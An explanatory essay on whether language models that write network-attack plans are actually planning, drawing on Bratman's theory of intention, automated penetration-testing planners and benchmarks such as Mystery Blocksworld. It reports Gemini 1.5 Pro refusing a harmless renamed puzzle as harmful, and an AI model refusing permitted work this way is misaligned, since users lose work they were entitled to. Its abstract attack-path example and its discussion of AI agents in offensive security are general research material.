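# Is a language model that writes a plausible hacking plan planning the hack?

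## What it means to plan a break-in, and how a language model writes a plan

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, and it can then answer questions, write software and, if asked, set out the steps of an attack on a computer network. Some of these plans read like the work of an expert. Whether the model has planned an attack depends on how it works and on what "plan" means, since the word covers several things that usually occur together in people.

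Suppose a company wants to know whether an outsider could reach its customer database. It hires a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weak points, and it also asks a language model. Both get the same description of the network. Outsiders can enter machine W, which holds a key, K. Machine A accepts K from W. The database, D, also accepts K, but only from A. The tester and the model write the same correct four-step plan: enter W, take K, open A from W, and open D from A. They may still have arrived at the plan in quite different ways, and they may do different things next.

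### Writing a plan, devising one, adopting one

Each page is plan text, meaning a written sequence of steps said to reach a goal, whoever or whatever produced it. Plan text is easy to produce, since a clerk or a photocopier can make more of it by copying the tester's page.

Devising a plan is harder, because it means choosing the steps by working out what each would do to the target and ruling out sequences that would fail. The tester devised her plan if she noticed that D rejects a key that comes from W and then looked for another way in.

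Adopting a plan means committing to carry it out, so that it governs what one does next. If the tester writes the page so that the company can close the hole, she has devised a break-in that she doesn't intend to commit. A thief who buys the page from her and follows it line by line has adopted a plan without devising one. Devising a plan and adopting it are therefore different things even in people, and experts dispute which of them, if either, a language model does.

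The distinction between knowing a plan and having one comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who worked with two computer scientists to build it into a design for artificial agents. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) gave their agent two stores. One, the "plan library", holds recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. The other holds the plans the agent has adopted, and they reserve the word "plan" for those.

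An adopted plan differs from a recipe because it gives the agent problems to solve and reasons to rule options out. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a woman who has decided to buy a book at a bookstore. She now has to work out which route to take and which credit card to use. If she means to pay in cash, she can't spend all her cash at lunch. A recipe for buying books that she merely remembers does neither. Bratman and colleagues thought any agent with limited time needs adopted plans, because an agent that weighed every option afresh at every moment would never get anything done. Their agent can still reopen a settled question when something important enough turns up. How easily it should do so has to be tuned, since an agent that reconsiders at every surprise loses the benefit of planning, while one that never reconsiders will run into trouble.

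Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) had already set out the theory behind this, treating intentions as elements of partial plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes its definition of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" that people tend to keep without reconsidering and use in further reasoning about means. Even a strong desire is not enough for an intention, because a person can want something without having settled on getting it.

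The 1988 design covers agents in general, "whether humans or robots", and describes commitment by what it does. Nothing in the description requires consciousness, so it does not exclude a language model in advance. But a model would have to show the same pattern of ruling out options, filling in steps and holding on to the plan. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that people in unstable surroundings often drop intentions without reconsidering them, and that a good theory of planning should allow for this. If he is right, a plan that someone abandons halfway may still have been an adopted plan.

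Some philosophers deny that intending is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which to intend something is to be already under way towards doing it, however slightly. On that view, an inner commitment is the wrong thing to look for. A model that has only written a page is not under way towards anything beyond it, but a model that is running commands on a network might be. The view has trouble explaining mistakes. Someone who takes a wrong turn while trying to walk home by the shortest route still seems to intend to take that route, yet it is odd to say he is under way on it.

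### Planning as search

Devising, unlike adopting, has an exact counterpart in computer science. Researchers in automated planning have built software that devises plans for decades, and they use a standard definition of the problem, which *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on assessing the security of networks, gives in compact form. A planning problem has four parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state I, and a goal G, which is a set of facts that should end up true. A state is just the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts that must hold before it can work, and effects: add(*a*), the facts it makes true, and del(*a*), the facts it makes false. If pre(*a*) holds in state *s*, the action leads to a new state:

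*s*′ = (*s* without del(*a*)) together with add(*a*)

A valid plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state I, meets each action's preconditions when that action is taken, and ends in a state that contains the goal conditions G.

Here is the company's network in that form.

| Action | What must hold first | What it makes true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| enter W | nothing | inside W |
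| take K | inside W | holding K |
| open A from W | inside W, holding K | inside A |
| open D from W | inside W, holding K, D accepts K from W | inside D |
| open D from A | inside A, holding K, D accepts K from A | inside D |

At the start, the attacker has not entered any system and has no credentials. D accepts K from A but not from W, and no action changes this.

Anyone who has read about break-ins will think of a shorter plan than the one on the two pages: enter W, take K, open D from W. This direct plan follows a familiar pattern (get in, find a key, use the key on the thing you came for), and its first two steps work. The last step fails because one of its three required conditions isn't met. The plan's wording doesn't show this, so the only way to find the failure is to track the state from step to step and compare it with the table.

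With five actions there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four steps, counting those that repeat a step. Only one works, because the attacker has to be in W before taking K, hold K before opening A, and be inside A before opening D. These four necessary actions fill all four steps and can only go in that order. A planner does not need to try all 625 sequences. At the start only "enter W" can run, which rules out the 500 sequences that begin with something else. Inside W, only "take K" changes anything. Once the attacker has K, the only action that changes anything is "open A from W", since "open D from W" lacks a precondition. After that, only "open D from A" adds anything. The planner checks at most five actions in each of four states, so it makes at most twenty checks.

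The planner could also work backwards from D. Two actions would get the attacker inside D, but one requires a fact that no action can make true, so the plan must end with the other. That means the attacker must get inside A first, and so on back to W. Either way, the planner rules out the direct plan because of facts about the network, regardless of how often people have used such a plan elsewhere.

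Security researchers have long described attacks in these terms. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, traces the practice to the "attack graphs" of the late 1990s, which model each attacker's action by what it requires and what it achieves. Mark Boddy and colleagues brought the problem to the automated planning community in 2005. Since 2010, Core Security has sold a testing tool that includes a planner, in which each action represents exploiting a publicly known security flaw. Hoffmann points out that when the goal is a single machine, finding the best plan in that model is the same as finding the shortest path through the network.

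Unlike a stock of ready-made attacks, search can turn up something new. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) compares planning with attack trees, which are diagrams in which people lay out in advance the ways to reach a goal. Trees are faster to compute with, but they cannot find an attack that arises from a combination of actions nobody foresaw. PDDL, the standard language for writing down actions' preconditions and effects, is still in use in October 2026. *CVE2AP* (2026) has language models generate attack paths in it.

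Core Security's planner is relevant to arguments about language models because it suggests that devising a plan takes much less of a mind than the word "devising" implies. The planner devises attack plans in the full sense of the definition, yet it has learned nothing from hackers' reports, and nobody is tempted to say it wants to break in anywhere. Hoffmann says it is mainly useful for finding attacks, rather than executing them, so that security staff know where to look.

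The planner must be given a map of the network, which Hoffmann acknowledges a real attacker doesn't have. The commercial tool scans the network first, then gives the planner the most plausible configuration as if it were certain. He and two colleagues tried a more realistic version, in which the attacker starts with a probability for each possible configuration and revises it after every observation, but the computation became infeasible for more than one machine at a time. Whether a plan is badly devised therefore depends on what the planner has been told. If the tester hadn't known D's rule, the direct plan would have been reasonable to try. In the example she knows the rule, and it is also in the model's input.

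It also follows that a list of steps is not enough evidence of planning. Katz, Kokel and colleagues complain in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, that researchers who test language models often leave the problem vague. They argue that a task with many steps is not automatically a planning problem. Someone has to define the states, the actions and the goal, and then check the output with a validator independent of the model. Without that, a reader who judges an attack plan is mostly judging whether it sounds right, as the direct plan does.

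### How a language model produces the page

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model by next-token prediction, showing it existing text and adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This procedure rewards the model for matching what people wrote. It doesn't test whether a plan would work, and it doesn't specify how the model should compute each probability.

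For very small models, theorists can say precisely what imitation leads to. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, treat planning as finding a path through a network of points. Their main experiments used 100 points joined at random and a one-layer transformer, the smallest version of the architecture behind today's language models. They showed it ten example paths for each of about a fifth of the connected pairs of points, then asked for paths between pairs it had never seen. They also proved what the best possible imitator would do, on the assumption that its choice depends only on the target and its current position. If N(*t*, *c*, *k*) is the number of times the examples go from *c* to *k* on the way to target *t*, then

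P(next is *k*, given *t* and *c*) = N(*t*, *c*, *k*) / (sum of N(*t*, *c*, *k*′) over every *k*′)

The model reproduces the frequencies in its training examples. If those examples never contain that target with that position, every output scores equally well in training.

In the case of the company's network, suppose the training texts contain a hundred reports (the numbers are invented) in which someone has access to an outward-facing machine, has a key and wants a database. In ninety of them the next step is to open the database directly, and in ten it is to go through another machine. An imitator of this kind will write the direct plan nine times out of ten. This is recombination, which means assembling a plan from pieces of known plans because they usually go together, without checking that they fit this target. Each step plausibly follows the one before, but the imitator never checks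 "open D from W" against D's rule.

A second weakness bears on the plan through A. An earlier analysis of the same kind of model, which Wang and colleagues build on, found that imitation does not teach it to chain connections together. If one example leads from W to A and another from A to D, but none leads from W towards D by way of A, the model does not learn that D can be reached from W. Wang and colleagues also tried Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks. Although every legal move appeared in its examples, the trained model captured some of them poorly, especially the rare ones.

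It is uncertain how far this applies to a large language model. The theorem's imitator receives only a target and a position. A large model receives the whole request, including the sentence about which connections D accepts, and that sentence can make the plan through A more probable. This might happen because the model tracks what each step achieves, or because reports containing such a sentence tend to go on to describe a detour, and the written plan would look the same in both cases.

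Developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, such as those that solve a task. Wang and colleagues credit it for the advance in planning that came with OpenAI's o1 family of models, and their mathematical explanation of why it helps is fairly deflationary. In the simplest version, where a correct path scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the training signal is the same as in imitation, except that the model now imitates only its own successful attempts. The model improves because its attempts include correct paths that were missing from the original examples, and these become new training material.

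In the invented case, ninety attempts in a hundred end with a refusal at D and score 0. The ten that go through A score 1, so the next round of training makes them more likely, and after enough rounds the model mostly writes the plan through A. But a model that never tried A would have no success to learn from. Wang and colleagues also found that the model's answers keep getting less varied, even after it solves every training problem. On a network with several ways in, such a model would tend to settle on one and stop offering the others.

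They examined Q-learning, an alternative method that can keep the variety. It works properly only if the trainers also score the individual steps and penalize every move between unconnected points. This penalty in effect builds a precondition check into the training.

So reinforcement learning ties a model's text to consequences in a way that imitation does not, but this does not yet amount to devising. A model could come out of such training with a well-selected habit of producing the right steps on this kind of network, without checking anything as it writes. The training also encourages models to write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. If that text includes "inside W, holding K, but D refuses K from W", it records the current state, and every later token can depend on that record. At least on the surface, the model is then carrying out the planner's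 procedure in prose.

### When the model can act

The last change comes when developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (Cho, 2026) describes this formally. The target is a state machine, which takes its current state and an input and returns a new state and an output. The attacker is a policy, a rule that produces the next input from the record of the interaction so far. Since the record and the next input are both text, a language model can serve as the policy. Cho also argues that for any attacker's policy a computer could follow, some language model could approximate it. This may well be true, but it shows only that such a model could exist, not that training will produce it. A policy also need not involve planning, since the one in Cho's own illustration works through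 a fixed list of guesses.

If an agent on the company's network starts with the direct plan, it enters W, takes K and tries D, where it is denied access. The denial goes into the record, so the model now predicts its next step from a text in which the direct plan has failed. It may well try A. Even a very stupid agent would get into D within twenty attempts if it tried the five actions in turn and could tell when something had changed.

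Twenty was also the upper limit on the planner's checks. But the planner checks its steps against a description, where a mistake has no consequences, while the agent checks them against a live network, where failed attempts take time and may leave traces in the logs. Hoffmann notes that some exploits can also crash the machine when they fail. Reaching D is therefore weak evidence that an agent devised its plan in advance, and the number of doors it tried on the way is better evidence.

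The loop also makes it possible for a model to adopt a plan, because the model keeps acting after it writes one. A plan written in a single reply has no later actions to govern. In an agent, a plan written at the start stays in the record, and the model predicts each later step from text that includes it. The plan can then play some of the roles Bratman described, such as setting the next problem to solve or keeping the agent away from a tempting file on W that has nothing to do with D. To test this, one could delete the plan from the record and run the agent again from the same point. If the agent's conduct changes, the written plan was governing it. If nothing changes, either the plan had no effect or whatever commitment there is lies somewhere other than in the written plan.

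## The case that models recombine plans they have read

People who doubt that a language model devises its attack plans usually concede that the plans read well and that some would work. But they argue that the model recombines steps from its training data, which includes security specialists' written accounts of many break-ins. When a plan works, they think it is because the target resembles others that people have written about.

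### Approximate retrieval

The best-known defender of this view is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares a large language model to an n-gram model, an older kind of program that predicts each word from the few before it by counting which words tend to follow which. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model, meaning that it predicts each token from the 3,000 before it.

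Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation piece by piece, mixing material from many sources. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval and thinks it accounts for both the models' inventiveness and their mistakes. It lets a model write a page that nobody has written before, but it also means nobody can count on the model to reproduce a page from its training data. In slides for a 2024 tutorial at ICML, a machine learning conference, he adds that cleverer prompts don't change this. A new prompt may produce the true answer, but only someone who already knows enough to recognise that answer can tell.

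He also argues from the amount of computation involved, since finding a plan can require a long search. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, point out that an ordinary language model's running time depends only on how much text it writes. The model therefore takes as long to write a four-step plan when the obvious steps work as when hundreds of alternatives need ruling out first. A program that searched would normally take longer in the second case.

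Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes for *The New Yorker*, argued in a 2024 post that planning means simulating the future, and that no amount of size or training will let a language model plan because its architecture is static and runs in only one direction. A reader objected under the post that this limit holds only for a single token, since the model runs again on its own output. The reader was right, and the objection matters because a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering can spend more computation on a harder problem. The argument from running time therefore applies best to models that answer straight away.

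Kambhampati's more durable point is that planning involves two jobs. One is knowing the subject: which actions exist, what they require and achieve, and which recipes people normally follow. The other is assembling this knowledge into a plan that will run, even though the steps can interfere with each other. He thinks models are very good at supplying the knowledge and that people mistake this for assembling a plan. A couple who ask for a wedding plan and never mean to follow it line by line won't notice that two of its steps clash. In the example of the company's network, it is general knowledge that a stolen key may open a database, but to assemble a working plan the model would have to take into account that D does not accept the key from W.

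A model might still do the assembly by criticising its own drafts. Kambhampati reports two studies from his laboratory in which self-criticism made the results worse, because the models of the time accepted bad solutions and rejected good ones. If that were generally true, it would count heavily against the idea that models devise plans. He suspects that in many impressive demonstrations a person rejected the bad plans. He compares these demonstrations to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioner. A security expert who tells the model "that won't work, try something else" until a good plan appears has supplied the reliable checking that Kambhampati thinks the model lacks.

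### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its data contains only the form.

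In their illustration, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and in time can predict how one castaway will answer the other. He then cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place, and he handles small talk well. One day the remaining castaway invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but he recalls that messages about ropes and nails used to get an enthusiastic reply, so he sends praise. Then a bear attacks the castaway, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave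 it a similar plea.

A network that nobody has written about would test a model in the same way that the catapult tests the octopus. If the model has learned only which sentences about attacks follow which, it should do well on routine targets and fail on unfamiliar ones.

The octopus analogy has two weaknesses. First, Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, but developers now also train models by letting them run programs and scoring the outcome. Second, much of what an attacker deals with is itself text. When Bender and Koller consider a model trained on Java programs, they have to specify that it never sees the programs' inputs and outputs, because those would give it evidence of what the code means. Public writing about computers often prints commands next to their results, so a model trained on it would learn a fair amount about how computers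 behave.

Even if the argument about meaning is right and language models understand nothing, they could still plan. The commercial attack planner described earlier devises attacks without understanding what a database is.

I find that the part of the story about the castaway survives better than the part about the octopus.

She takes the praise for the catapult as a real answer because people who write in English usually mean something by it, so she supplies the meaning herself. Someone who reads a fluent attack plan may likewise assume that the writer checked it when nobody did.

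### Why attack plans are easy to imitate

A model that recombines what it has read has unusually good material in computer security. Researchers publish descriptions of flaws, companies publish accounts of intrusions they suffered, and players in hacking contests explain how they solved each puzzle. In many of these texts, the attacker finds a way in, looks around, gains more access and moves on to the next machine. A plan pieced together from them will sound expert if it follows this order and uses the right technical names, because experts wrote the pieces.

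Written accounts of hacking are probably also lopsided, because people mostly write up attempts that succeeded and have little reason to list everything that failed. These texts give a model many examples of which step follows which, but fewer of a sensible step failing because of some local rule. The model would need that kind of information to detect the flaw in the direct plan.

Most readers can't make up for this by checking the plan themselves. Kambhampati mentions travel guidebooks that people generated with language models and sold online. Buyers discovered the problem only when they tried to use them. A manager who reads an attack plan is even less likely to discover a problem, since she will probably never try the plan. A recombined plan can still be harmful, because companies run much the same products and a plan that worked elsewhere may well work again.

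### A puzzle with the names changed

A model could produce a correct plan by recombining plans it has read or by devising a new one, so correctness alone doesn't show which happened. Kambhampati compares the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have told interviewers something about the first candidates who heard it, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. His remedy for planning tests is to change all the names in a problem but keep its logic the same, so that remembered text is of little use.

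The usual problem is Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks with one hand. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kambhampati's group disguised this puzzle, an idea they borrowed from planning researcher Drew McDermott's Mystery domain. They made one version with misleading English words and another with random strings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the misleading words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on the table has the property "planet", a block with nothing on it has "province", and "a is on b" becomes "a craves b".

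*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) includes a typical problem. At the start, a craves b, b craves c, c and d have "planet", a and d have "province", and there is "harmony", which means that the hand is empty. The goal is for a to crave d and for c to crave a. In plain terms, block a sits on b, which sits on c, and d stands alone. The solver has to build a new stack with d at the bottom, a in the middle and c on top, which can be done in six steps.

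| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack a from b | feast a from b |
| 2 | stack a on d | overcome a from d |
| 3 | unstack b from c | feast b from c |
| 4 | put down b | succumb b |
| 5 | pick up c | attack c |
| 6 | stack c on a | overcome c from a |

Both columns are equally easy for a conventional planner, because it uses the names only to tell things apart. A language model that relied on what people have written about blocks should do much worse on the right-hand column.

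Early models solved very few disguised planning problems. On 600 problems disguised with misleading words, GPT-3 solved none and a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. With one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 ordinary problems but only 26 of the disguised ones. *PlanBench* (2022), the Arizona group's collection of planning tests, reports that it solved 12 when the disguise used random names. The group took these results as a sign of pattern matching.

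By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the dictionary for translating the disguised puzzle back into blocks, it still solved only 10%. They have no score for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the disguised problems because it refused to answer on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. They don't say which words triggered the refusals, but the puzzle's instructions mention attacking things.

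*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a failure very close to pure recombination. The model had been trained to write plans, but never for the disguised puzzle. When given that puzzle, it tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld, even with the first step supplied as a hint. Those actions often formed a plan that could be executed in ordinary Blocksworld.

Low scores on renamed puzzles should be interpreted with care, because names carry information. A person would probably also be slower with "feast" and "province", at least until she spotted the blocks. The effect can also be gradual. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of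 them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. With so few problems, the small differences mean little, but the overall fall is probably real. It's hard to sort this model into "plans" or "recalls", because the names helped it a great deal but it still solved 16 problems without them.

### The retests

The contrast in the early results became less sharp with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". But they also reported that o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of 110 larger problems, which needed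 at least 20 steps, even with the ordinary names.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, then tested models on much harder problems. They used eight puzzle domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where research groups' planning programs compete. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include running a lift, delivering packages, directing planetary rovers and Sokoban, where a player has to push boxes onto marked squares. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The Arizona group's standard problems had three to five blocks, while the new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477. Each model got one attempt per task and could use no tools, and a separate program checked every step of its plan.

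For comparison, they ran LAMA, a strong conventional planner, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. They also made an obfuscated copy of every task by replacing the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gives these results.

| System | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Obfuscated tasks solved, of 360 |
| --- | --- | --- |
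| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the standard tasks but solved about a quarter fewer when the names were random. DeepSeek R1 solved about two fifths fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer overall, and it did better with random names in four of the eight domains. In Blocksworld it solved 21 tasks with the real names and 28 with random ones, which is hard to explain if it was relying on remembered text about blocks.

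A later version of the paper extends the comparison back to GPT-3.5 and forward to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 standard tasks and 231 obfuscated ones, while the winner of the last planning competition solved 234 standard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90 more standard tasks and 85 more obfuscated ones than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the first version, though the comparison is approximate because Corrêa and colleagues changed some of the settings between versions. These gains are nearly equal, whereas if familiar wording explained the improvement, we would expect a large gain on the standard tasks and a small one on the obfuscated tasks.

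Several of the valid plans in the first version also had more than 500 steps, and one wrong step would have invalidated any of them. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 500-step plan would be valid less than once in a hundred attempts. The model's procedure must therefore keep fairly good track of what is true after each step, whether in its chain of thought or in its internal computation.

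Someone who favours recombination can still point out that these puzzles are famous. Corrêa and colleagues report that models recognised the renamed puzzles, and a model that recognises Blocksworld behind the random strings can use what it has read about Blocksworld. A solver can also always succeed by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. If it knows this method, it may not need to search, even when the plan has hundreds of steps.

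The scores for separate domains give this some support. In the first version, all three models beat LAMA at Spanner, where much of the solution is picking up every spanner on the way to the gate, and at Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches. They did worse than LAMA at Sokoban, where looking ahead matters more because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can ruin the attempt. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 standard Sokoban tasks and 7 of the obfuscated ones. DeepSeek R1 solved 10 standard tasks and no obfuscated ones.

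So much of the models' success may come from known methods rather than from search. Applying a known method is still different from recombining plans. Once the names are random strings, a model can recognise Blocksworld only from the preconditions and effects of its actions, and it then has to apply the method correctly to a few hundred particular blocks. Human experts also solve most problems by recognising what kind of problem they have. Kambhampati's group proposed renaming as a way to separate retrieval from planning, and by that standard the best language models now do more than retrieve.

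### What the renamed puzzles leave open

Before these results appeared, Kambhampati had argued that training a model on planning problems and their solutions turns planning into a memory task, much as a person who practises enough stops having to think. On his account, better scores after training show that the model has more to retrieve. The theoretical work on reinforcement learning described earlier gives this some support, since in the simplest case the model learns by imitating its own past successes. But the argument gets weaker as the test problems differ more from those in training, because if solving new tasks with random names and hundreds of objects counts as "retrieval", then so does almost any learned skill.

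The Arizona group also rejects the chain of thought as evidence that models plan, though it is the most natural evidence for that view and often looks like a planner at work. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people shouldn't read it as a record of reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls such text "mumblings". When his laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes produced an invalid trace with a correct answer.

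This is a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof that the model checked its plan. The model may still have checked it, because the checking may happen outside the written reasoning. The length of that reasoning is also evidence, whatever the words mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro used considerably more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks than on standard ones, and o1-preview's use tended to rise with the length of the shortest solution before levelling off. Plain recall would not obviously need more effort for a longer solution.

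Critics also object that planning with a language model comes without guarantees. LAMA returns only valid plans, while a language model can present a wrong plan in confident language. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) call direct planning by language models unsound and incomplete, meaning that the plans may be invalid and the model may miss a plan that exists. They would rather have the model write a conventional solver, which people can verify once and then run with little compute.

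The lack of a guarantee is clearest when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. They note that this matters in network security, where a defender may want to certify that no attack on a system can succeed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its fifty, and the systems recognised the impossibility in under 10% of episodes. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were well behind the best available.

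For the company in the example, this is a serious limitation. If D accepted no key from anywhere, a model with this weakness would probably still write a plan for reaching it, and the plan would probably read just as well as the correct one. An intruder needs guarantees less, because one working plan is enough and a failed one may do them little harm. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that a model never devises plans, since human penetration testers devise them without proving that they have found every route.

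Speed, memory use and price matter for whether anyone should use models to plan, but they have even less to do with whether models plan, since a slow and expensive planner is still a planner. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,000 GiB of specialised memory for DeepSeek R1. Their GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents for each of the 720 prompts. In 2024 o1-preview had cost 42 cents per problem on far smaller puzzles, which the conventional planner Fast Downward solved on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second.

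The objection most relevant to hacking is that the prompt supplies the kind of information an intruder would have to discover. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a complete list of actions with their preconditions and effects, a complete description of the starting state, two worked examples from other puzzles and a checklist of common mistakes. An intruder has to find out which machines exist, what runs on them and what they will accept, and the owner has every reason to hide those facts. In Kambhampati's terms, the puzzles provide the planning knowledge and test only whether a model can assemble it into a plan.

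This limits what we can infer about attacks from the puzzle scores. A model that solves 231 obfuscated tasks can assemble a long plan from rules that are complete and true, but it may not notice when a rule is missing or when a rule it remembers from other networks doesn't hold on this one. Unlike the puzzles, real networks don't have scrambled names. A product's name can help a model recall what people have written about the product's weaknesses, so recall is far more useful for attacking a real network than for solving Mystery Blocksworld.

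But the commercial attack planner also needs a map, and nobody concludes from this that it doesn't devise its plans. The objection shows that the puzzles leave out a large part of hacking, but a model given the rules may still be using them.

Some newer experiments require the model to find out more for itself. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared systems that received the whole task description and returned a complete plan with agents that had to look up information and act step by step, where a single impermissible action ended the attempt. The best system that planned in advance solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while no agent that acted step by step solved more than 40%. Yet an agent could have requested the full description, planned in advance and then carried out the plan, so the interactive version was no harder in principle. The agents mostly acted without checking the current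 state, and most of their failures came from attempting a step whose preconditions were not met.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) also withholds the rules, so the model has to write them from what it observes and revise them as new observations come in. One prompt tells it to assume nothing beyond the information given, and to settle for a useful subgoal if that information isn't enough to solve the problem. This is much closer to the position of an intruder, for whom a rule remembered from another network is at best a guess about the current one.

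## The case that producing a working plan is planning

Someone who thinks language models plan can accept that their attack plans are made of material from other people's reports. The argument on this side starts from the finished plan and asks how it came to fit its target:

1. A plan that works on an unfamiliar target has to fit facts about how that target responds, such as which machines a database accepts a key from.
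2. Almost every other sequence of steps that someone could write down for that target would fail.
3. A working plan is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, so something must have selected it over the sequences that fail.
4. Selecting steps by what they would do to the target is devising a plan, whether or not anyone goes on to carry it out.

On the company's network, only one of the 625 possible four-step sequences gets an intruder into D. A program that wrote sequences at random would have about a 15% chance of writing that one in a hundred attempts. If a model writes it on the first attempt, and does as well on other networks, we can rule out luck.

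A working plan is stronger evidence of planning when the target is harder to hack. If every machine on a network accepted the same key, most plausible plans would work, so success would be weak evidence that the model had planned.

It also doesn't follow that the model did the selecting. A security expert may have discarded the drafts that wouldn't work, as Kambhampati suspects of many demonstrations. Or feedback from the network may have eliminated the wrong steps, as when an agent tries one option after another. In an attack of 32 steps with five choices at each, such an agent needs at most 5 × 32 = 160 attempts, provided that wrong attempts have no penalty and it can tell when a step has worked. Without that feedback, it would have to choose among 5³² (about 2.3 × 10²²) complete sequences. So the argument is strongest for a plan that the model writes in full before anyone tries any of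 it.

### An oracle that only lists plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is a lightly fictionalised conversation between its author, who writes as Raemon, and John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want). Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He points out that he has said nothing about anyone choosing a plan or acting on one, which he says matters because "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans".

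He then applies this to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The number of possible plans is exponentially large and most of them don't work, so he thinks people are badly wrong to imagine that if they asked an oracle for a hundred plans, about half would be reasonable. An oracle that returned a working plan would already have done the hard part, even though it never acted.

Wentworth's character thinks most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining power, usually in ways that are bad for people, so an oracle isn't safe merely because it leaves the acting to others. A reader can reject this claim about safety and still agree that the hard part is finding a working plan.

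A reply under the post describes a limit on what an oracle could write. In an unpredictable world, a complete plan needs a branch for every way each step might turn out, so it soon becomes too large to write down. A plan with only two possible outcomes at each of 32 steps would have more than four billion branches. The practical way to shorten it is to write something like "do the experiment and think about the results", which leaves the rest of the planning to the reader.

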